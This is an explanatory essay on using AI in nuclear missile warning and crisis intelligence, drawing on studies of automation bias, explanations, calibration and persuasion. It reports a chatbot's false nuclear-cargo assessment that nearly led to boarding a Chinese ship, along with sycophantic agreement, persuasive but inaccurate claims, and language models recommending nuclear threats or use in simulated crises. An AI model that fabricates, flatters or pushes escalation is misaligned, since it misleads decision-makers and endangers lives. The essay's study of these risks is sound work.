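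In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, does not mention nuclear warning, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents it mainly as an aid to missile defence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses it as a sign of where nuclear warning could go, which is a reasonable inference but not an announced plan.

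The request calls for "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from, but also for software that finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". These requirements are in tension because a person who could not have found a pattern will also struggle to tell whether it is real.

### What an officer needs in order to doubt a machine

To question a warning well, an officer needs to see the data behind it, know how the system tends to fail, have another source that does not share its errors, and have time to use all three.

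| | Radar plot | Rule-based alarm, such as the Soviet satellite computer's | Learned classifier that combines many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying data | The operator sees the echoes | The crew can look at the satellite's picture | Too many feeds to view in a few minutes |
| How it fails | Operators learn common faults through practice | Engineers can read the rules and look for weak points | Testers have to find failures by trial |
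| Independent source | Any other type of sensor | Ground radars, once they could have seen the missiles | Only sources that the classifier does not already use |
| Time | Reading the plot takes time, but is itself a check | The alarm is quick and the check is slower | The answer takes seconds and the check may take longest |

The older systems were less transparent than the table suggests. At Pearl Harbor, only the two privates saw the radar echoes, while Lieutenant Tyler had a phone call and a plotting board. In 1960, officers heard about an attack only after a computer had interpreted echoes from the Moon. Petrov understood the satellite computer's checks because he had worked on its algorithms, but few duty officers had done such work.

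Lin identifies a real difference, however. An engineer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but an advanced learned system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the system reached a conclusion.

The difference between readable rules and a learned system matters more before and after a crisis than during one, because nobody would trace a program line by line during an attack warning. Engineers who can read the rules may notice that low sunlight could cause errors, and can warn the crews. After a false alarm, they can find the faulty rule. With a learned system, they would have to feed it thousands of altered signals and see which ones it gets wrong. That can work well, but only for conditions that somebody thinks of testing.

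#### When the second source is already inside the machine

When a classifier combines many inputs, an officer can mistakenly count the same evidence twice, and better engineering of the classifier would not prevent this. Suppose the invented sensor from earlier is a classifier that uses both satellites and radars, and that a faulty radar reading causes a false alarm. At the lower base rate, the alarm means a 1% chance of attack. An officer who checks the radar screen will see the same faulty reading. If the officer takes it for independent confirmation, the officer's estimate will jump to 99%, when it should have stayed at 1%.

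Lin argues that an AI combining data from all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies everything the sensors would show during one. But this depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, might have noticed the mismatch, as the officers did. An AI that received its data from the computer contaminated by the test data would not have noticed, and officers who saw only its assessment would have had no way to discover the error.

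Leaders may not know that AI contributed to an assessment, and so may not think to question its role. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries that results from AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems could reach nuclear decision-makers unlabeled. He wants analysts to disclose the use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. With that disclosure, a commander would know to ask about the AI's role, though the assessment would be no easier to check.

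The wording on a screen can also hide an inference. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". The red message is more urgent in both colour and wording, and it adds a claim about why the missile is being fuelled. An analyst may be able to confirm the fuelling from a satellite photograph, but not its purpose.

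#### Whether a faster answer leaves more time

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that somebody still has to check the output of machine-learning systems, and that this could use up the extra thinking time that supporters hope faster software will give leaders. They say checking is necessary because high average accuracy does not show that the system is right in a particular case, learned systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would make, and their reasoning is hard to follow.

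If software delivers an assessment two minutes sooner than a human team would, but the assessment takes three minutes longer to check, the president has one minute less to decide. The first of their reasons applies equally to radars and people, so it does not show that a learned system needs a longer check. The second may even make checking easier, because a crew that can see the picture, as Petrov's could, should catch an error obvious to the human eye.

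The Defense Innovation Unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The three-second difference could matter for an automated interceptor, but for a warning officer it matters far less than whether commanders allow several minutes to check the results.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The Pentagon's request for transparent reasoning assumes that people who can see why a machine reached its answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine and with online volunteers, and have found much less benefit than one might expect.

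Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice they received came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in very old patients.

| | Change in accuracy from an unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
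| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were highlighted areas of the X-ray. For the biased models, these included areas unrelated to the illness, which should have revealed the bias. The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

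Explanations can also make people accept more advice, both good and bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had online workers judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but explaining its answers did not improve them further. The explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

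An explanation of a machine-learning assessment comes from the same system as the assessment, and usually from the same data, so it adds no independent evidence. It may still feel like evidence, because people are used to colleagues who can give reasons only if they have thought about the problem. It also offers an easy substitute for checking. For example, highlighting a bright spot on a satellite image would show an officer which part of the image the software had relied on, but not whether the light came from a rocket engine or from sunlight on a cloud.

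Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Care to Explain?*, an experiment with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area highlighted, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians with highlighting were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Highlighting also led physicians to spend less time considering the advice. Some of the cases the AI got wrong may have been hard for anyone, so the low scores don't measure automation bias alone.

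Explanations work better when they make the answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with AI help. When the mazes were hard to solve unaided, an explanation that made errors easy to see made people less likely to accept wrong answers. By that standard, a warning system should show officers where the Sun was in relation to the satellite and which radar reports are overdue. Officers can confirm both quickly, which makes them far more useful than an account of how the software weighed its inputs.

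#### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied when people saw an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. Some decided for themselves before seeing its answer, some had to wait for the answer, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simply showing the answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

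A warning centre could use the first design for live warnings as well as for practice on recorded launches. But the design relies on people forming their own opinion, which anyone can do about a plate of food. Officers who have kept up the skill can do it with a satellite image, but probably not with dozens of feeds in two minutes. Forced reflection therefore depends on access to the underlying data, which a combined assessment tends to remove.

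In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve their decisions, and that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust. They think it is more promising to get people to verify the output.

The largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pools 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where the person was better alone. Providing explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference.

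The result suggests that officers contribute most when they know something the machine does not. It does not show that a good warning system should work without people, because these averages, like the overall scores in Skitka's cockpit experiment, are a poor guide to rare but serious errors.

### How learned systems could make doubt easier

The same technology could help officers reject false alarms. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. If this made false alarms rarer without causing more missed attacks, officers would have to overrule a machine less often.

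Some of these benefits do not need machine learning. After June 1980, NORAD dealt with its faulty test message by changing the format and adding a display. The workshop report recommends comparing any proposed AI with simpler upgrades and procedural changes, and detecting broken sensors is a good place to start.

A learned system could also flag a signal as unlike anything in its training data, which would be useful when the signal comes from an unexpected reflection or a large research rocket. But Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, points out that there are no real data from a nuclear conflict to train on. A real attack might therefore look unfamiliar too. Such a flag should prompt an officer to look at the data, but dismissing the alarm because of it would be dangerous.

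Like Burga, Higgins proposes several algorithms trained on different data, and also wants a warning system that still works if the AI fails. Different training data would protect against a flaw in one dataset, but would do little to prevent a false alarm from sunlight reflecting off clouds if every algorithm analyzed the same satellite image.

A machine-learning system may in one respect be easier to question than a person. Officers could rerun the software without the satellite data, whereas a colleague who has seen the satellite report cannot forget it and judge the remaining evidence afresh. If the software no longer reported an attack, the officers would know that its assessment had depended on that one source. The rerun could take seconds if the designers had built and tested the option beforehand. Engineers can also test the software on every recorded launch, which is more launches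 than any officer could assess in a career.

Those tests provide much stronger evidence about detection than about judging intent, because none of the recorded launches was a nuclear attack. Lin considers a use of AI less risky when there is a clear standard of truth, people have enough time to review the output, and they can carry on without the AI. Software that separates missiles from reflections could meet the first and last of these conditions, while software that declares an attack would lack a clear standard of truth and probably leave too little time for review.

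### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies compares a learned classifier with an older display on the same warning. Researchers could do so by giving warning officers identical simulated events in one of three forms: sensor displays alone, an alarm with written rules, or an assessment from a learned classifier. Half of each group could also open the original sensor data. The alarm and the classifier would have to be wrong on the same events, or any difference between the groups might reflect the kind of mistake rather than how hard each system was to question.

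The events should include false alarms, real attacks that the machine reports, and real attacks that it misses. The researchers should record what each officer opened and when, and repeat the test with time limits of three and ten minutes. This would fit with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which calls for tests of false alarms and of the whole human-AI team in realistic conditions.

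The study would need many participants. Officers who saw several errors would become suspicious, so each could face only one or two. If 60% of one group and 40% of another caught a single error, the study would need about 100 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Six groups would require about 600 people, so the researchers might have to begin with cadets.

If access to the sensor data let officers catch the classifier's errors as often as the older alarm's, designers should focus on keeping those data easy to open. If officers with access still caught fewer of the classifier's errors, the machine-learning assessment itself would be harder to question, and there would be a strong case for hiding it until officers had recorded their own assessments.

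## Written assessments from language models in a crisis

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes whole paragraphs of assessment, while a missile-warning classifier puts a label on a signal. In spring 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of such an assessment from a language model.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report had circulated across the military, warning that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot,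 which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation.

### What the account rests on

Everything known about the incident comes from CNN's unnamed sources, who did not all vouch for the same details. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* distinguishes some of the claims by how many sources made them.

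| Claim or question | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unclear |
| What checks the report had passed before it circulated | Unknown |

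The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told Europa Press that the department would not discuss specific intelligence reports but remained committed to "rigorous verification" of all of them (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026).

Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented an item or read too much into industrial equipment that a weapons programme could also use. A human analyst could easily have made the second mistake.

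The press summaries also disagree about where the classified material came from. Most say the chatbot drew on government holdings, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied it. The analyst already had the means to check the answer if they supplied the material, but may never have read it if the chatbot found it.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but that depends on how China would have responded. In 1993, US intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the error led to a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but the Yinhe case is a reason not to assume that war was the likely outcome.

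Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without comparing it with the manifest. It is less accurate for the officials who prepared the boarding, because they apparently didn't know that AI had helped produce the report until they examined it, and so had been trusting a colleague rather than a machine.

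### Why the format mattered

Writing a standard intelligence report used to take hours of work by somebody who had read the underlying material, so the format gave officials some evidence that a person had checked the facts. Software can now produce the same format in seconds from an answer nobody has checked, which makes the format weak evidence that a report is reliable.

Shanahan worries about unlabelled AI results reaching nuclear decision-makers, and almost exactly that seems to have happened here, at a lower level. Someone might have asked for the manifest earlier if the results had been labelled.

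The report may also have seemed to have support from several sources, because it drew on the manifest, public information and signals intelligence. But if only the chatbot's misreading of one item connected the others to nuclear weapons, those other items added no support.

Similar reports could reach commanders from many offices. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Some said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several thought younger analysts trusted it too readily. A Pentagon official quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI before its launch. Most of the platform's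 users presumably don't work on intelligence, but if one in 100,000 passed on a serious error each week, 2 million users would pass on 20.

### How a written assessment differs from an alarm

Petrov's computer alarm came with no explanation, so he looked for evidence of his own. A language model's written assessment includes reasons, and a reader who finds them sensible may feel that the assessment has already been checked.

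Readers may not be able to tell where those reasons came from. An assessment might state that a ship is carrying "high-strength steel tubes of a type used in uranium centrifuges" when the manifest listed only steel tubes and the model added the strength and the centrifuges. The sentence would read the same if every word had come from the manifest. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always briefed without explaining where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

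An officer can also argue with a language model. If the officer points out that oil companies buy steel tubes too, the model may reply fluently within seconds. The reply is useful if it cites a line in the manifest that the officer can open. If it only adds more argument, it should change the officer's mind very little, because the model could probably have written something equally persuasive if the claim were false.

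A written assessment is in one way easier to check than an alarm, because a reader can ask for the document behind each statement. Someone looked closely at the report on the Chinese ship, and that was enough to stop the operation, but a president with seven minutes could not check a report that closely.

Written assessments from language models would probably do the most harm before a missile warning, by leading leaders to expect an attack, which would make them more likely to believe a false alarm. The KGB's RYaN computer model carried the same risk.

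### How sure a model seems

Readers tend to overestimate how likely a language model's answers are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with the model's explanation. People estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had computed for its answers. People were overconfident in the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

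The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal probability. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So part of the problem was the wording, which designers can change.

Exam-style questions have little in common with a military briefing, where officials can consult a specialist or postpone a decision. But an official reading about an unfamiliar cargo is much like a participant facing an unfamiliar question, because neither can judge the answer from what they already know.

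In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested plain expressions of doubt by having 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with its answers less often and gave more correct answers overall, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

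Intelligence reports are usually impersonal, so if the chatbot hedged its first answer about the Chinese ship, the second use of AI may have weakened or dropped the hedge. CNN's sources gave no wording from either step, so this is only a possibility. Officials have more practice than Kim's participants at reading cautious language, which might make them more sensitive to a hedge or more used to ignoring it.

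### What reasons add to a bare answer

A language model may influence people more when it gives arguments for its answer than when it only states the answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which actors gave wrong answers to see whether a volunteer would go along. The study, a preprint from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, used 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas in which one person might die to save several.

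A control group answered without any influence. A second group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI. One of these groups heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the script went against what people normally consider right.

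The researchers measured conformity as the distance from reference answers, so lower numbers mean more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations, which is a large difference. A randomly chosen person from the group given reasons would have conformed more than a randomly chosen person from the other AI group about 71% of the time.

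This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Venerina and colleagues say they took the reference answers from the control group, but they wrote the script to contradict that group, so it is unclear why closeness to the reference should count as following the script. Moral dilemmas also have no factual answer, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a principle. An official deciding whether to board a ship faces a factual question first, and could look for evidence. But the justifications contained no facts, so if they did sway people this much, a report full of specific-sounding facts might sway them more.

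Research on persuasion supports that suspicion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

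In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

Both studies tested AI that had the goal of persuading members of the public, who had little professional reason to defend their opinions. An intelligence analyst's chatbot normally has no such goal, and officials at a briefing have colleagues who may disagree. The studies therefore do not show how often officials would accept a false assessment. However, they make it unsafe to assume that people will notice weak evidence behind a well-written assessment, particularly since military readers expect a good report to contain many facts.

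### When the model agrees with the person asking

Besides persuading people to change their opinions, a language model can do harm by agreeing with what they already believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An analyst who already suspects a weapons shipment might ask, "Which of these items could be nuclear components?" This wording makes the model more likely to find some. Asking "What are these items normally used for?" might produce a different report on the same manifest. Nobody has published what the analyst in the Chinese ship case asked.

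Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received agreeable answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable answers as better.

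An intelligence dispute is very different from a quarrel with a friend, and analysts have professional reasons to want the truth. But participants' preference for agreeable answers is a problem in any setting, because users who like a tool for agreeing with them are unlikely to report that as a fault.

Having officers decide before they see the AI's answer does not help if they then tell the model their decision when asking for its opinion, because it may only repeat their view.

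Suppose an officer is 70% sure of an assessment, and a model agrees with correct assessments 95% of the time and with wrong ones 80% of the time. The model's agreement should raise the officer's confidence only to 73%. If the officer instead treats the model like an independent colleague who agrees with correct assessments 90% of the time and with wrong ones 10% of the time, their confidence will rise to 95%. Two people can test the model by presenting it with opposite views in separate sessions. If it agrees with both, its agreement is not evidence for either view.

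The players in Pogrebna and Paul's simulated crisis saw some AI output that contradicted them, though they tended to set it aside. A sycophantic model might not contradict its users at all.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

Models may also give reckless advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often (1.9% of the time), but it also recommended no escalation most often (58%).

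The benchmark has no correct answers, and a threat may sometimes be sensible, so the percentages alone do not prove that the advice was bad. The inconsistency is more troubling. When the researchers gave the same model each escalation prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. An official who reads one well-argued recommendation cannot tell that another attempt might have argued for something else. Running the question several times would take little effort and at least expose the disagreement.

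Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of the models. Staff writing a prompt in a real crisis would probably include similar sentences without thinking that they might influence the model's choice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Deadlines changed how the models played, and one that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. The study covered only 21 games, and its models were asked to win rather than to advise. But leaders responding to a missile warning also face a deadline, so testing a model without one could make it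 look safer than it would be under that pressure.

These experiments used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which already have successors, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. Neither study measured whether a person would have followed the models' advice.

### Asking a model to argue the other side

One reply to many of these worries is that a language model will produce arguments against an assessment as readily as for it. Before sending out a report, an analyst could ask a second model for the best case that the cargo was harmless. The model could produce objections in seconds, without the delay, friction with colleagues or career risk that can come with a human devil's advocate.

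There is some evidence that watching models debate helps people judge their answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about stories they could not read. With no help, they were right 60% of the time. When two models that had read the story argued for different answers, people who judged the debate were right 88% of the time.

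The models in that experiment could quote the story, and software checked that the quotations were real. That may account for much of the benefit. If two models argued about a ship without showing its manifest, officials would have no firm evidence to compare. And if both models relied on the same mistaken translation of an intercepted message, neither would expose the error.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) found a smaller benefit in experiments where 80 online workers checked factual claims. Workers relied too heavily on a model's explanation when it was wrong. Showing them explanations both for and against the claim reduced this problem, but workers who saw both did no better than those who read passages from a search engine. In the case of the Chinese ship, opening the manifest might have been as useful as reading arguments for and against.

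*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) studied groups, which are closer to a command post than individuals working alone. It found signs that groups relied on an AI's recommendation more appropriately when a language model argued against it, and the groups did not find the work much harder. But the participants were members of the public with no deadline, and the researchers describe the benefit only as potential.

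A model instructed to disagree will also disagree with a true warning, so its disagreement is not evidence that the warning is false. Officials who forgot this could dismiss a real attack. Automatic objections attached to every report could also become a formality even faster than the human objections Betts described.

A second model could be told to list each factual claim in a report, link it to the original document, and mark the claims for which it found no source, which is a narrower instruction than "argue against this". An officer can check such a list without deciding which model argues better. There would be time to do this in a crisis over a ship that takes days to cross an ocean. For a missile warning, staff would have to prepare the list before the alarm, while they were still judging the other side's intentions.

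## Telling decision-makers how sure the machine is

Suppose warning software reports a missile attack, and the officer briefing the president says the software is "95% confident". That could mean that the system detects 95% of attacks, that 95% of its alarms are true, or that a machine-learning model scored this signal 0.95 out of 1.

Only the second meaning, the share of alarms that are true, gives the president the likelihood of an attack. Nobody could have measured that share, because every report of a nuclear attack so far has been false. For the hypothetical sensor described earlier, 95% of alarms would be true only if an attack came about every eleven days.

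If the officer means that the system detects 95% of attacks, then by Bayes' rule the chance of an attack is about 1% at the lower base rate and 90% at the higher one. A president who had decided to launch if the chance of an attack reached 80% might hear "95%" in peacetime and believe it had passed that threshold.

A raw score can mislead even more. Suppose engineers trained the model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless signals. A score of 0.95 could be accurate for that mixture, but in a crisis with one attack in 1,000 windows, the same signal would mean only a 2% chance of attack. Engineers could adjust the score, but they would have to assume a base rate that nobody knows.

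### Checking a machine's confidence

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, engineers group past cases by the confidence the system gave them and count how often it was right in each group. If the system gave 1,000 signals a 90% chance of being missiles and only 700 were missiles, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each forecast and what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

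A calibrated system can still be useless. If one signal in 100 comes from a missile, software that gives every signal a 1% chance of coming from one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell missiles from anything else.

Overconfidence is sometimes easy to correct. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that many modern image-recognition networks were overconfident, and that rescaling their outputs by a single number, chosen using extra test cases, removed most of the overconfidence. Warning centres could use recorded launches to make this correction for the question "Is this a missile?", but not for "Is this a nuclear attack?"

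#### How many clean tests are enough

Without real attacks, engineers can test detection only on simulations. They can count false alarms in normal operation, but even if they find none, the rate may not be zero. If the false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so after *n* trials without a false alarm, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

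To claim a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. If each trial is a half-hour window, that takes about 20 months. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Half-hour windows are not fully independent either. The alignment of Sun, satellite and missile field that probably caused Petrov's alarm occurs only at certain times, so thousands of windows without a false alarm at other times would be no evidence about it. Peacetime windows are also poor evidence about a crisis, when false alarms are probably more common. Collecting 30,000 windows during crises would take about 45 crises of two weeks each.

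A system that detects 300 simulated attacks out of 300 probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. That estimate may not hold for real attacks, because if the simulator's designers were wrong about how an enemy missile burns, all 300 tests share the mistake.

#### Signals unlike the test cases

Calibration describes average performance on cases like those in the test. A classifier whose only categories are "missile", "aircraft" and "sunlight" has to divide its confidence among those three, even when the signal comes from something else. It may give "missile" 95% only because the signal looks even less like the other two.

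Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on images that became steadily more distorted. The classifiers became less accurate and their stated confidence less reliable. Rescaling the confidence scores, which had worked on ordinary images, was no longer enough. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best, but calibration still got worse.

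A model's confidence is least reliable in the cases where officers most need it, such as when the radar at Thule detected the Moon or when a research rocket was larger than any before it.

### What "high confidence" has meant in missile warning

Warning crews already report their confidence in grades, which are no, medium or high in Blair's schedule. The grades have not always meant the same thing. In the mid-1980s, NORAD's commander reported high or low confidence, and high confidence required confirmation from more than one family of sensors. Under the Cold War rule that gave intelligence the same weight as a sensor, one family was enough. In Blair's schedule, teams can report high confidence at minute 4, but ground radars detect intercontinental missiles at minute 10 at the earliest. A president who believed that "high" always meant satellites plus radar would think the evidence was much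 stronger than it was.

Colours can be just as confusing. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses uses them to grade how much of a threat area each type of sensor covers. Red means less than 25%, yellow 25% to just under 75%, and green 75% or more. A green system could therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. For one type of satellite used in regional warning, however, green means that two satellites can see the whole area from different angles.

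The instruction's script for a first spoken report of a regional missile launch includes the number of launches, the country and the areas at risk, but not how sure the crew is. The missile warning centre then gives regional commanders a "worst case" account and points out any information it knows to be false. A president considering retaliation would also need to know how likely the worst case is.

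### Words and numbers

Sherman Kent, who helped found modern US intelligence analysis, discovered in 1951 that his colleagues understood the same expression of probability differently. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

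In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) that the written report to President Kennedy described the odds only as "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

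US intelligence agencies now have a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These ranges suit ordinary intelligence reports better than launch decisions. If a mistaken launch would be 30 times as bad as a missed chance to launch, the threshold for launching is about 97%, and "almost certain" covers probabilities both above and below it. At the other end, the list has no term for a chance of 1 in 10,000.

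The directive also tells analysts not to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a probability. Confidence and probability are different. One officer might put the chance of attack at 50% because the satellites have reported and the radars have not, while another might give the same figure after every sensor has reported. The first estimate could change completely within minutes, but the second probably will not. NORAD's single grade does not distinguish between the two estimates.

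Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that readers tended to interpret the probability terms in reports by the UN's climate panel as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had a table translating the terms into numbers. Putting the numerical range beside the term in each sentence worked better. Choosing terms to fit how people already use them also helps. In two studies reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017), people understood lists designed this way better than the climate panel's list or the official US and British intelligence lists.

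#### Whether numbers create false confidence

Some intelligence agencies have resisted expressing likelihood in numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts that it did not condone using percentages this way in its products. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts of world events to test whether precise probabilities carry more information than broad ranges. Rounding the forecasts to the ranges represented by intelligence analysts' terms for probability made them less accurate. But those forecasters could learn from the outcomes of many questions, so the result does not show that anyone can tell a 96% chance of nuclear attack from a 98% chance.

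*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) examines whether numbers make readers reckless. In the study, 407 national security officials, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel, read about proposed operations. They saw the probabilities either in words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%.

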